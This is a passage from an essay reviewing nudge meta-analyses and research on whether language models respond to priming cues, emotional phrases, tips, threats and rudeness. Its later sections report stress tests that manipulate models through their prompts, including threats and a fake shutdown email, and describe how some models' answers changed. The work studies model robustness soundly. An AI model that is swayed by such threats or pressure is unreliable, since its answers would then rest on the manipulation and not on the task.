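In *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, September 2026), Ulrich Schimmack objects to the reanalyses. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 91% of the observed effects are positive, but the corrected models place the centre of the true effects near zero. Because these models use a symmetric bell curve, they imply that almost as many nudges do harm as do good. Few negative results appear in the literature, which the models explain through the assumption that researchers did not publish them.

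Schimmack proposes another explanation, that most nudges may do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. This would also produce a published record with many small positive effects, few negative ones and a long tail of large ones. He argues that the published results alone can't show which explanation is right, so the near-zero average comes from the assumed shape of the distribution of effects.

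One way to test this argument is to work out what the symmetric model implies. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics, Maier and colleagues put the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.321. If the effects follow a bell curve with that width, centred on 0.04, then 45% of nudges backfire, and about one in seven backfire by more than d = 0.3, which seems like a lot. The complete government record had a clearly positive average, and DellaVigna and Linos describe its results as varying little. Those trials mostly tested letters and emails, so other kinds of nudge could still backfire often, but the trials provide no evidence that they do.

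DellaVigna and Linos also found the usual bell curve too restrictive for their journal data. When they used a mixture of bell curves instead, which need not be symmetric, the corrected average was 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.9. Schimmack is therefore right that the assumed shape matters, but the average still fell by more than half when they did not assume symmetry.

His own explanation does not easily account for how few results are negative. If most true effects are close to zero, chance should push many observed effects below it. A nudge with a true effect of 0.1, tested on two groups of 100 people, will appear to backfire about 24% of the time, but only 9% of the observed effects were zero or negative. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that in four of six areas of behaviour the effects stop abruptly at or just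 below zero. Unless the studies were very large, sampling error would normally spread some results further below zero. Some unfavourable results are therefore probably missing, even if few nudges truly do harm.

Some estimates do not assume a symmetric spread. Szaszi and colleagues calculated an average of 0.07 across adequately powered studies, and DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges in well-powered journal studies raised uptake by about one percentage point, much like the government nudges. An average of exactly zero therefore depends heavily on that assumption, but there is evidence for an average far below 0.43 without it. Large studies may test milder nudges, though, in which case these estimates would be too low for stronger ones.

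Schimmack prefers to average only the true effects that are positive. This gives 0.26 under the model used by Maier and colleagues and 0.44 under a selection model like the one used by Szaszi and colleagues. These figures are the average benefit of the nudges that help. They would be above zero even if nudges did harm as often as good, because an average of only positive effects is always positive. Someone choosing a new nudge does not know in advance whether it will help.

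Schimmack also analysed the positive results with his own method, which does not assume a bell curve. He estimated that about 72% of the significant results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly. If that is right, most of the published successes are not flukes. But the method leaves the amount of selection very uncertain, and he acknowledges that it could be substantial.

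### What does an average over unlike nudges mean?

Simonsohn and his co-authors think that neither 0.43 nor 0.04 is a meaningful average. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) they looked up the studies behind the smallest and largest effects of reminders and of nudges about food. The smallest reminder effect came from a Danish canteen that labelled a vegetarian meal "dish of the day". Four of 37 students chose the meal when it had the label, compared with seven of 47 when it didn't. The largest came from an American study in which researchers texted teenagers to go to bed. The texts had no significant effect in the full sample of 46 but had a significant effect among the 20 White students, and the meta-analysis included only that second result.

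The largest food effect, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, said it involved no nudge. Schimmack adds that the figure is so high partly because everyone who finished the dish had the same score, which reduced the standard deviation. The effect on calories eaten in the whole meal was about 0.8.

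The *Rejoinder* answers with the example of restaurant ratings. Most people would trust an average of 4.7 stars from 200 diners over 5 stars from two, because they expect the second score to fall as more ratings come in. The bedtime result of d = 1.18 from 20 teenagers should be doubted for the same reason. When Maier and colleagues combine it with their estimates for other assistance nudges, they get 0.07.

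Someone who knows only that a proposal is "a nudge" should start from the average effect across nudge studies, and a startling result from 20 people should change that estimate very little. A health service usually knows much more, such as whether it is planning a text message or a default, and should start from studies of that method. Pooling results also doesn't correct for including the wrong ones. Studies of larger portions and results from a hand-picked subgroup would distort the average even after careful correction for publication bias.

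### Do larger collections settle the matter?

Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 meta-analyses, covering 6,327 randomised trials on health, finance and sustainability. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 afterwards, with an interval of 0.044 to 0.08. This is good evidence for a small positive average, but the collection included financial incentives as well as nudges.

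*Assessing nudge impact* (2025), by Hu, Xia and colleagues, covers only nudges. According to the summary in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, it combines 14 meta-analyses of 1,638 studies and finds an uncorrected average effect of 0.27. One type of correction for publication bias gave 0.29, while a correction for the larger effects in small studies gave 0.004. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can go too far. Their data provide little basis for choosing between the two corrected figures, because there are only 14 averages and most of the underlying reviews are of low quality.

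The same problem arises in research on climate-friendly behaviour. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 effects from 91 studies that used information, appeals, nudges and similar methods without payment. The unadjusted average was 0.093 in the desired direction. After adjustment it was zero, and the data were 63.5 times more probable under a zero average than under a nonzero one. But when the team left out the models based on standard errors and used only selection models, the average was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive.

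The interventions the reviewers classed as nudges did somewhat better than the rest. Their average effect fell from 0.35 to 0.17 after adjustment, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, but it was based on only 11 effects. The review's evidence against an average effect therefore applies much more to a broad mixture of campaigns than to nudges in the narrow sense.

Some of these arguments don't apply to preregistered studies. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a meta-analysis in which preregistered nudge studies had an average effect of 0.23. This is about half the headline figure from Mertens and colleagues, but well above the 0.02 found in preregistered studies of social priming. The comparison is a little unfair to priming, since most of the preregistered priming studies were replications. Preregistered studies can also go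 unpublished, so even 0.23 may be too high.

### Which nudges have the best support?

The evidence that nudges work is strongest for defaults. Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.62 for them, and they cite an earlier meta-analysis of defaults alone that found 0.68. Neither figure is corrected for publication bias. In 2022, Szaszi and colleagues advised against expecting large and consistent effects from nudges, but made an exception for defaults. The government average of 1.4 points doesn't cover defaults, because the nudge units had run only one trial of them and DellaVigna and Linos left it out.

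Defaults also work unusually directly, since the default option takes effect if a person does nothing. The priming effects that survived also had a short path from cue to response. Simonsohn and his co-authors add that publication bias may even make published studies understate the effect of defaults, because researchers have little reason to publish another demonstration of such a well-known effect.

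In a famous comparison, countries that register everyone as an organ donor unless they object have registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher than countries where people must sign up. This shows that few people object, but not that more people have decided to donate, and the comparison was not a randomized experiment. Defaults can also have modest effects. When economists booking a conference had to opt out of a fee to offset the carbon from their flights, 44% paid it, compared with 39% when they had to opt in.

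Defaults can also fail or backfire. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues cites a meta-analysis in which 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found the opposite of the intended effect. In one trial, patients given a pre-booked colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than patients who had to book their own.

Messages about what other people do have weaker support. They did produce one of the field's best-known successes, when British tax authorities told late payers that nine out of ten people pay on time and revenue rose by millions of pounds. For health behaviour, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* combined 89 studies and found a small positive effect that disappeared after correction for publication bias. The corrected evidence moderately favoured no average effect, though results varied widely between studies.

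### Why effects shrink at scale

A nudge can work in a trial and still have little effect when a government adopts it. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined two reasons for this, using 123 earlier trials and two large experiments on Covid-19 vaccination in California.

The first reason is that the measured effect depends on what researchers count. In one of the vaccination experiments, text reminders to a hospital system's patients raised vaccinations at that system by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. When the team counted vaccinations anywhere in California, the gain was 1.0 point over the same four weeks and 0.05 points over eight weeks, which was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the extra patients would have been vaccinated elsewhere or a little later. The reminders changed behaviour, and earlier vaccination is useful in an epidemic, but they hardly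 changed how many people were eventually vaccinated.

The second reason is motivation. Reminders had less effect on people who had not had a recent flu shot and on people in Republican-leaning counties, where willingness to be vaccinated was lower. Across the 123 trials, nudges also had smaller effects when few people in the comparison group took the desired action. Saccardo and colleagues conclude that nudges mainly help people do things they already partly intend to do. If so, an early trial among willing volunteers will exaggerate the effect in the wider population.

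This pattern may be partly arithmetic. A nudge that raises everyone's odds of acting by 10% adds 2.4 percentage points when half of people would act anyway, but about 0.5 points when 5% would. Effects in percentage points therefore tend to be smaller where few people would act anyway, even if the nudge works equally well on everyone.

Saccardo and colleagues also found larger effects in academic trials than in those run by government units. Even after they allowed for publication bias, differences in motivation and in what researchers counted helped to explain the gap. The 70% that DellaVigna and Linos attribute to selective publication is an estimate from one model, and part of it could reflect these differences instead.

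### A zero average and no effect anywhere

Maier and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that some nudges might be effective, but many readers took its title to mean that nudges do not work. In the *Rejoinder*, they say they would now call the paper "No Overall Evidence" and point out that their overall result was undecided. A lack of evidence for an average effect is different from evidence that the average is zero, and even if the average were zero, there could be large effects that cancel out.

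In their 2025 review, Szaszi and colleagues compare nudges to an imaginary sleeping pill with the same average effect and the same variation. The pill adds an average of eight minutes of sleep a night, but it could add as much as 108 minutes or take away 92. Such a pill clearly affects sleep, but people should know more about it before taking it.

Maier and colleagues found an average effect of zero for financial nudges and no evidence that effects varied between studies, which comes close to the stronger claim that nothing works. Taken literally, this means that preselecting a type of car insurance has no more effect than reminding borrowers of a promise to repay. Simonsohn and colleagues consider that implausible and suspect that the statistical correction is at fault.

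But variation in nudge effects is useful only to someone who can predict it, and Szaszi and colleagues report that experts struggle to forecast which nudges will work even when they know the population, setting and timing. Testing one nudge repeatedly in different groups is more reliable, for people or for AI agents. Researchers tested a default in 11 groups of participants. It had a significant effect in ten of them, and the effect size ranged from about d = 0.2 to 0.9.

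## Should language models be expected to respond to cues as people do?

When someone reports that an unnoticed cue changes what people do, the replication record supports a starting guess of no effect, but for language models that guess is almost always wrong. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely put a model of the standard design into different internal states. The model computes next-token probabilities from its internal state alone.

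The proof works because the state depends very smoothly on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For any two prompts, the states therefore match either at every setting of the parameters or at a vanishingly small share of settings. The team ruled out the first option by constructing a setting where the states differ, and showed that ordinary training from a random start almost surely avoids the exceptional settings. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no matching states. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the difference, so an extra comma could change the next token's probability by only a millionth.

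"No effect" is therefore a poor null hypothesis when testing whether a cue changes a model's output. The open questions are how much the cue changes it, in what direction, and how widely the effect generalizes.

Some changes in probability do not change the meaning of an answer. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of two differently worded recommendations of the same radiation therapy. Its test samples many answers to the prompt with and without a change, then scores how similar in meaning the original answers are to one another and to the new ones. The gap between these two sets of scores measures the size of the effect. Shuffling the answers between the two groups shows how often chance alone would produce so large a gap, which gives a p-value. The test does not measure the direction of the change,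 so a claim that a cue makes a model more generous, for example, needs a further measure.

### Sensitivity and control

A system can be sensitive to small changes even if no one can use them to steer it. In *The piranha problem*, Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2021) use the walking experiment to show why large, predictable effects must be rare. Suppose 100 independent cues each change walking speed by 13%, and each is present half the time. On a logarithmic scale, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 × log(1.13), or 0.61. Unnoticed cues would then routinely speed people up or slow them down by a factor of about 1.8, which is absurd.

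The same limit applies to a model's test scores. Independent cues cannot together explain more than all of the variation in an outcome, so 100 of them cannot each have a correlation above 0.1 with it. For cues that are present half the time, this is a Cohen's d of about 0.2. Larger effects are possible if the cues interact, so that a phrase helps in one prompt and hurts in another, but then nobody could predict its effect in a new prompt.

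### Testing a model again and again

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without a cue from an identical starting point, because the model's parameters stay fixed between runs and it starts afresh unless the surrounding software supplies earlier text. This isn't possible with a student who has unscrambled sentences about old age, since she cannot return to the state she was in before. Testing a model this way resembles the within-person designs that made semantic priming easy to detect in people.

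Samples from a model also cost very little. Detecting a shift from 50% to 50.1% with 80% power takes about four million answers in each condition, which is impractical to collect from students but possible with a model if researchers can cover the cost. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, researchers can read the probabilities directly and don't need samples. However, even a sample of four million answers is evidence only about the model that produced them.

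Exact replication is also possible, at least in principle. Thinking Machines traced most of the variation at temperature zero to changes in how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. Software that keeps the order fixed removes this variation but runs more slowly. Bargh could object that the Brussels team had changed the word list and the instructions, but that kind of objection would not apply to a researcher who reruns the same files on the same model.

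That advantage lasts only while the model is available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of them, the developer had already retired the model by publication or had set a retirement date within two years of publication. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study were gone when the researchers checked again, and that the provider had withdrawn some only a month after the measurements.

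Researchers cannot safely substitute a newer version of a model for an older one. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, their performance at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% in three months, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy of the older version.

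### Famous experiments in the training text

Psychologists try to recruit people who do not know what an experiment is about, but language models learn from text that includes priming studies and their results. A model may therefore reproduce a famous effect because it has learned what participants in that experiment are supposed to do.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with several classic experiments. He named the experiment in some prompts and presented the same task as routine in others. He also compared the textbook version with one built from invented material. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

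| Effect | People | Not named: textbook / invented | Named: textbook / invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: agreeing with a group's wrong answer | 37% | 0% / 0% | 83% / 39% |
| Framing: extra preference for the safe option when outcomes are described as gains | 50 points | 2 / 2 points | 62 / 79 points |
| Anchoring: pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, where 1 is complete | 0.49 | 0 / 0.95 | 0 / 1.01 |
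| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue after investing | 35 points | 0 / 0 points | 0 / 0 points |

The model showed conformity and framing effects only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity task, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the group. But the name may have acted as an instruction, since "conformity experiment" hints at what to do. Bose has not yet tested this by giving a task the wrong name.

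Llama 3.3 70B showed the clearest sign of memorisation. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, the model agreed with the group 46% of the time on the textbook task and 4% of the time on the invented one. The invented task was also harder for the Llama models, which could explain part of the difference.

Anchoring followed a different pattern. An arbitrary number had no influence when the model could answer from its training, but it almost entirely determined the answer when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that using the only number available may be sensible rather than biased. People fall between these extremes, partly because they often partly know the answer.

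*Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) argues that models' humanlike responses to priming are not merely recalled from published studies. The researchers gave models sentences about unity or proportionality before a game in which players contribute to a common fund. As in related experiments on people, the unity sentences led to larger contributions, and the effect faded over later rounds. The researchers took the fading as evidence that the models were not repeating published results, because the human studies had used other games. This is weak evidence, since a model could learn from those studies that priming fades and apply the pattern to a new game.

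### Priming between words

Word-level priming in models is much better established. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) made the closest comparison with people by testing repetition priming, in which a word is easier to process the second time it appears. They compared seven base models, which have only learned to continue text, with eight instruct models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Each model classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Every noun appeared four times, with one to 15 other words between appearances, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt.

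By the fourth appearance, all seven base models favoured the correct answer much more strongly, with the log odds rising by 5.0 to 6.9 regardless of how many words came in between. Most instruct models gained less, and their gains tended to fade as more words came in between. Two instruct models did worse than on the first appearance. When forty people did a version of the task with ten of the nouns, their response times fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds. Their gains also faded with distance but never reversed.

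Much of the base models' gain came from the earlier answers rather than the repeated words. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, about 15% of the effect remained in base models, and most instruct models did worse than on the first appearance. Ren and Wang also disabled the ten attention heads most closely linked to the effect. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. In the base version of Llama 3, disabling these heads cut the gain from 6.9 to 2.6, while disabling random heads left it at 6.1. Disabling the linked heads barely changed the instruct version's results.

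Language models also tend to repeat the sentence structure they have just read. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven base models complete sentences after reading one like "gave the man the book" or "gave the book to the man". On average, models used the structure with "to" in 27% of completions after an unrelated sentence that used it, and in 20% after one that used the other structure. The structure without "to" was rarer, but its share rose from 4% to 9% when the earlier sentence used it, and to 21% when the new sentence also began with a person just mentioned. Completions that copied the structure also repeated more words from the earlier sentence and were closer to it in meaning.

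These percentages depend on an automatic classifier. In a smaller set that the researchers labelled by hand, most differences were in the same direction, but only one of the six comparisons with unprompted completions was significant.

Both experiments resemble semantic priming in people, in that the cue and the response are closely related, the response follows within the same text, and each model responds to many items. They differ from it in that one concerns repeated words and the other grammar. Unlike in people, the effect of a repeated word does not fade in base models, perhaps because the earlier text remains fully available to them.

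### A pronoun that should not matter

Contextual invariance means that an answer stays the same when the surrounding text changes in ways irrelevant to the question. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 sentence templates and five models. In one template, a mechanic tells a customer that the repair is finished, and the model chooses "he" or "she" for the mechanic. The researchers sometimes added a sentence that called the customer "he" or "she", which gives no information about the mechanic.

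The customer's pronoun often changed which pronoun the models chose for the mechanic. In most models, it predicted that choice better than gender stereotypes, grammar or the order of the options did. Four of the five models tended to follow stereotypes about the person's role without the extra sentence, but mostly stopped doing so when it was included. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had smaller effects in every model except Llama 3.1 8B.

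Kumar and colleagues checked whether models might just be repeating the last pronoun. They paired the templates and tested whether fixed tendencies, shifted by the added pronoun, could account for the answers to each pair. These tendencies could not explain the answers in 19% to 52% of pairs, depending on the model. This share also changed with the prompt's format. For GPT OSS 20B, it was more than a quarter when the prompt listed the masculine option first, and 3% when it listed the feminine option first.

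This is strong evidence that models are sensitive to the cue, but a cue whose influence depends on the order of two options is a poor means of control. The researchers did not give the task to people, so it is also unclear whether models differ from people here.

### The closest match to social priming

Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, ran an experiment much more like Bargh's. He showed six models pictures of kind or selfish behaviour before they played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. He reworded the game to make it less recognisable. Five of the models defected significantly more often after selfish pictures, and Llama 3.2 showed no difference.

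The reported effect sizes are very large, up to d = 1.97 for Qwen 2.5 VL, but they are about 40% higher than the usual formula gives from Ong's averages and standard deviations. They also make the practical difference look larger than it is. GPT-4o has a reported d of 1.31, yet its defections rose only from 0.6 to 3.2 in 200 rounds. Qwen's rose more substantially, from 60 to 77.

The rounds without a picture complicate the explanation. Qwen defected in 80 of 200 such rounds, so selfish pictures did not make it defect more than usual. For Pixtral-12B, seeing any picture mattered more than what the picture showed. It defected 74 times without a picture, 126 times after kind pictures and 147 times after selfish ones.

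The effect also shrank when Ong asked models to reason step by step. The gap between the two kinds of picture fell from 17 defections to 4 in Qwen and from 20 to 1 in Pixtral, and neither remaining gap was significant. Telling models to ignore the picture helped much less and reliably reduced the effect only in GPT-4o.

The resemblance to social priming has limits. The students in Bargh's experiment saw the cue in one task and walked down a corridor later, whereas the models received the picture together with the decision. "Without noticing" also has no clear meaning for a model, because its whole prompt enters the calculation.

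### Why word-level priming does not imply control over decisions

One word can change a language model's next word, but this is weak evidence that small cues control its decisions. The same inference failed in people, where semantic priming replicated and social priming mostly did not. In the word-level experiments on models, the response closely resembles the cue: a repeated noun brings back its earlier label, and a pronoun brings another pronoun. But a decision to cooperate or to buy something depends on much else in the prompt.

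A shift in probability also changes a decision only if the options are close. In Ren and Wang's experiment, repeating a word roughly doubled a base model's odds of answering correctly when the earlier answers were removed. If a model chose an option 50% of the time, a cue that doubled its odds would raise that share to 67%. If the model chose the other option 99% of the time, the same cue would lower that share only to 98%. Kumar and colleagues found some of the largest shifts in GPT OSS 20B, which started out nearly balanced between "he" and "she".

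Ren and Wang also found weaker word-level priming in instruct models, which are the models that usually make decisions, as chatbots or agents. Among the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5, the effect shrank as the models got larger and reversed in the largest one tested. That model has only 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the far larger models behind commercial agents.

Bose's results show that influence on decisions can be selective. Five unanimous wrong answers are much more direct pressure than a stray pronoun, yet they never swayed gpt-oss-120B in 120 trials of the unnamed textbook task. Ong's results show that some cues do change decisions, at least in models that answer without reasoning first.

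A direct test would measure, in the same models, how much a cue changes the probability of related words and how often it changes a choice. If word-level priming led to control over decisions, the models with the strongest priming should also change their choices most often. None of these teams made that comparison.

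## Do emotional phrases, tips and threats make a model perform better?

Chatbot users are often advised to plead with the model, promise it money or threaten it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". These claims are easier to test than claims about priming, because the outcome is usually the share of questions a model answers correctly. Most tests find an average effect close to zero. Such phrases change the performance of a few models, but some of those models perform worse.

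### How EmotionPrompt reached 115%

The best-known claim comes from Li and colleagues, who called their method EmotionPrompt. Their eleven additions to prompts include the sentence about someone's career, "You'd better be sure" and "Take pride in your work and give it your best". They tested these on 24 fairly easy tasks and 21 harder ones from the BIG-Bench collection. People wrote some of the original prompts, and a program wrote the others. The table shows the BIG-Bench scores, averaged over six models, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 matches human experts.

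| Who wrote the original prompts | No added sentence | Average of the eleven sentences | Best sentence | Relative gain, average | Relative gain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4% | 17% |
| A program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 118% | 213% |

The headline 115% is the mean of 17% and 213%. Both percentages use the best sentence, chosen after the scores were known. Choosing it that way produces an apparent gain even if no sentence has any effect. The 213% is also a gain over a score barely above guessing. Even with the best emotional sentence, the program's prompts scored lower than the human prompts did without one.

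Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, recalculated the gains from the original paper's scores, using the average sentence instead of the best one, and got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all tasks. They blame the difference on cherry-picking, but their figures match the published scores only if the program's prompts are also left out. With those prompts included, the average sentence still gives a mean gain of 61% on BIG-Bench. The 115% therefore depends on the weak starting prompts as well as on the choice of the best sentence. When the starting prompt was a normal human one, the average gain was 0.45 points on a 100-point scale.

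Li and colleagues also wrote that the improvement was consistent across models, but on the easier tasks, with human prompts and no worked examples, the emotional sentences on average lowered the scores of three of the six models. GPT-4's score fell from 80.75% to 78.96%, while that of a smaller model, Vicuna, rose from 44.91% to 50.56%. The sentence about a career worked best on the easier tasks but did poorly on BIG-Bench. The sentence that worked best on BIG-Bench also asked the model to explain its main reasons and state its confidence, so the improvement may not have come from emotion.

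The team also reported more truthful answers on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaged over the eleven sentences, Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 77% to 82%, but its share of informative answers fell from 32% to 5%. An answer that makes no claim can count as truthful. ChatGPT improved on both measures, from 75% to 80% for truthful answers and from 53% to 68% for informative ones. That result is more encouraging, but it covers only one model from 2023.

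### A replication on newer models

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tested emotional sentences and four other prompting techniques on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3. They had found many faulty questions in popular tests, so they hand-picked 150 sound ones from each of five reasoning tests, 750 in all.

| Technique | What the team added to the question | Change in average accuracy |
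|---|---|---|
| Emotional sentence | One of ten sentences, picked at random | +1% (p = 0.74) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's think step by step" | 0% (p = 0.8) |
| Expert role | A description of the model as an expert | +1% (p = 0.21) |
| User biography | A highly educated or poorly educated user | −1% for each (p = 0.20 and 0.27) |
| Re-reading | The same question again | Significant gains only for the two Llama 3 models |

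These averages are more informative than the results for single models. With 150 questions in each condition, one model's score on one test had to change by about 11 points to be significant. An emotional sentence raised the smaller Llama 3 model's score on one test by 8.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.16). Asking the larger one to think step by step significantly lowered its score on another test, by 11.3 points. A true effect had to be about 15 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The team also seems to have analysed the answers with and without each addition as if they came from different questions, which loses some of the statistical power gained by asking the same questions twice.

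Pooling the results gives a much better test, because all six models answered all 750 questions. The team would probably have detected an average gain of five points from emotional sentences, but could easily have missed a gain of one point.

These were also conceptual replications, since Vaugrante and colleagues changed the models, the questions and the answer format together, and in some cases the outcome they measured. The original study of expert roles had a language model judge the quality of GPT-4's answers, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues counted correct answers. Their result is evidence against a general gain in reasoning, but it does not rule out that expert roles made the original answers better written. They also suggest that asking for step-by-step reasoning may have helped older models, and that newer ones often reason that way without being asked.

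These differences matter less for EmotionPrompt. Li and colleagues had also found almost no gain from the average emotional sentence with human-written prompts, so the new result conflicts only with their headline claim.

### Tips and threats

In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran the most direct test of tips and threats. They added eight texts to exam questions. Some promised the model a thousand or a trillion dollars, and others threatened to punch it, report it to HR or kick a puppy. The other three were the career sentence from EmotionPrompt, a fake email about shutting the model down, and a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment.

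The group tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The researchers asked every question 25 times with each text and 25 times without any.

The researchers concluded that threats and tips have no meaningful effect on performance. That is a fair summary for the three OpenAI models, which together showed one significant difference from the plain prompt, but the Gemini models showed 14. Each test involved 40 comparisons, so about two per test should be significant by chance. The researchers found five on the science test and ten on the engineering test. So some of the texts did affect the Gemini models, though not always for the better. The fake email sharply lowered their engineering scores because they responded to it instead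 of answering the question.

The cancer story produced the largest improvement, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by nearly ten points. But it also told the model that it was an expert, which might have mattered more. In a later study by the same group, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), telling Gemini 2.0 Flash it was an engineering expert raised its MMLU-Pro score by 8.9 points, with no mention of money or illness. Nobody has separated the two parts of the cancer story, so either or both could explain its effect.

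### Expert roles and step-by-step reasoning

Basil and colleagues tested six models with eleven roles, eight of them experts in different subjects. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored significantly higher on MMLU-Pro with any of the expert roles, and no expert role reliably helped any model on the science test. Matching the expert to the subject did not help either. Roles that implied ignorance, such as a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often lowered scores.

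Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on the science test when told that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. The role itself is unlikely to explain the gain. Basil and colleagues call it a quirk of the model, but it could also be chance, because the science test alone involved 66 comparisons with the plain prompt.

Meincke, a co-author, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people first assumed expert roles would really help, but that "it matters less today". The group's results on step-by-step reasoning fit the idea that a technique can become outdated. In a report summarised in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, ordinary models asked to reason step by step improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Models trained to reason before answering gained very little from the request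 and took 20% to 80% longer.

### Large swings on single questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They put each of 198 science questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times with each wording. Averaged over the questions, the two wordings gave similar results, with a significant difference in only one of six comparisons. The instruction on how to format the answer mattered more. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points.

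On one individual question, however, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording than with the other. On another question, the order reversed and the gap was 63 points.

Such swings can cancel out in the average. Suppose a threat raises a model's success rate by 30 points on each of 20 questions, lowers it by 30 points on each of another 20, and does nothing on the remaining 160. The average effect is zero, even though the success rate changed by 30 points on one question in five. Such effects are useful for control only if someone can predict which questions will improve and which will get worse.

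The swings in that report are too large to be sampling noise. With 100 answers per wording, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of at most seven points. But the group ran this test at temperature zero, which can exaggerate small effects.

The later test of tips and threats used a temperature of 1 and found swings of up to 36 points, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If these figures compare 25 answers with 25, the standard error of the difference is 14 points for a question that the model gets right half the time. Among 198 such questions, two or three would differ by 36 points or more even if the threat had no effect. Picking the largest swings from many questions exaggerates the effect of tips and threats, just as picking the best of eleven sentences exaggerates that sentence's benefit.

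Someone who tries a trick once can't tell these cases apart. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and 1,000 people get a wrong answer, add a threat and ask again. About 500 of them will get the right answer even if the threat does nothing. Asking again without the threat would have worked just as often, but few people would think to try that, and those who got the right answer after a threat have more reason to tell others about it.

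Even when a phrase really improves the answer to one question, that is weak evidence that it will improve the answer to the next. But a company that uses the same instructions for thousands of similar tasks can test a phrase on a large sample of them and keep it if the average result improves. For this reason, Basil and colleagues recommend trying several prompts for a specific use.

### Can anyone predict which phrase will help?

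Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tried to turn the swings in performance into a usable method. They first put short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six tests. Most of the effects on Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 were close to zero. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion was consistently best. Stronger wording, such as "extremely angry" instead of "angry", made little further difference on medical questions.

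In their tests of four models on school mathematics problems, adding an emotional sentence before the problem changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, though some paraphrases may have made the problem harder to understand.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. On five of the tests, it did modestly better than using no emotional sentence and at least as well as the average fixed emotion. This is some evidence that the swings are predictable. It does not show that emotion caused the gains, because the team did not train a similar program to choose among six neutral sentences. Such a program might have done equally well just by having several wordings to choose from.

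### Rudeness and its retest

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025) reported that GPT-4o did better when users were rude. Its average score was 84.8% with very rude openings, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and 80.8% with very polite ones. The p-value rounded to zero.

But the test had only 50 questions, so the four-point difference amounts to two questions. The researchers ran the test ten times and calculated the p-value from the variation between runs. This p-value can show that GPT-4o does better on those 50 questions when insulted, but not that it would do better on other questions.

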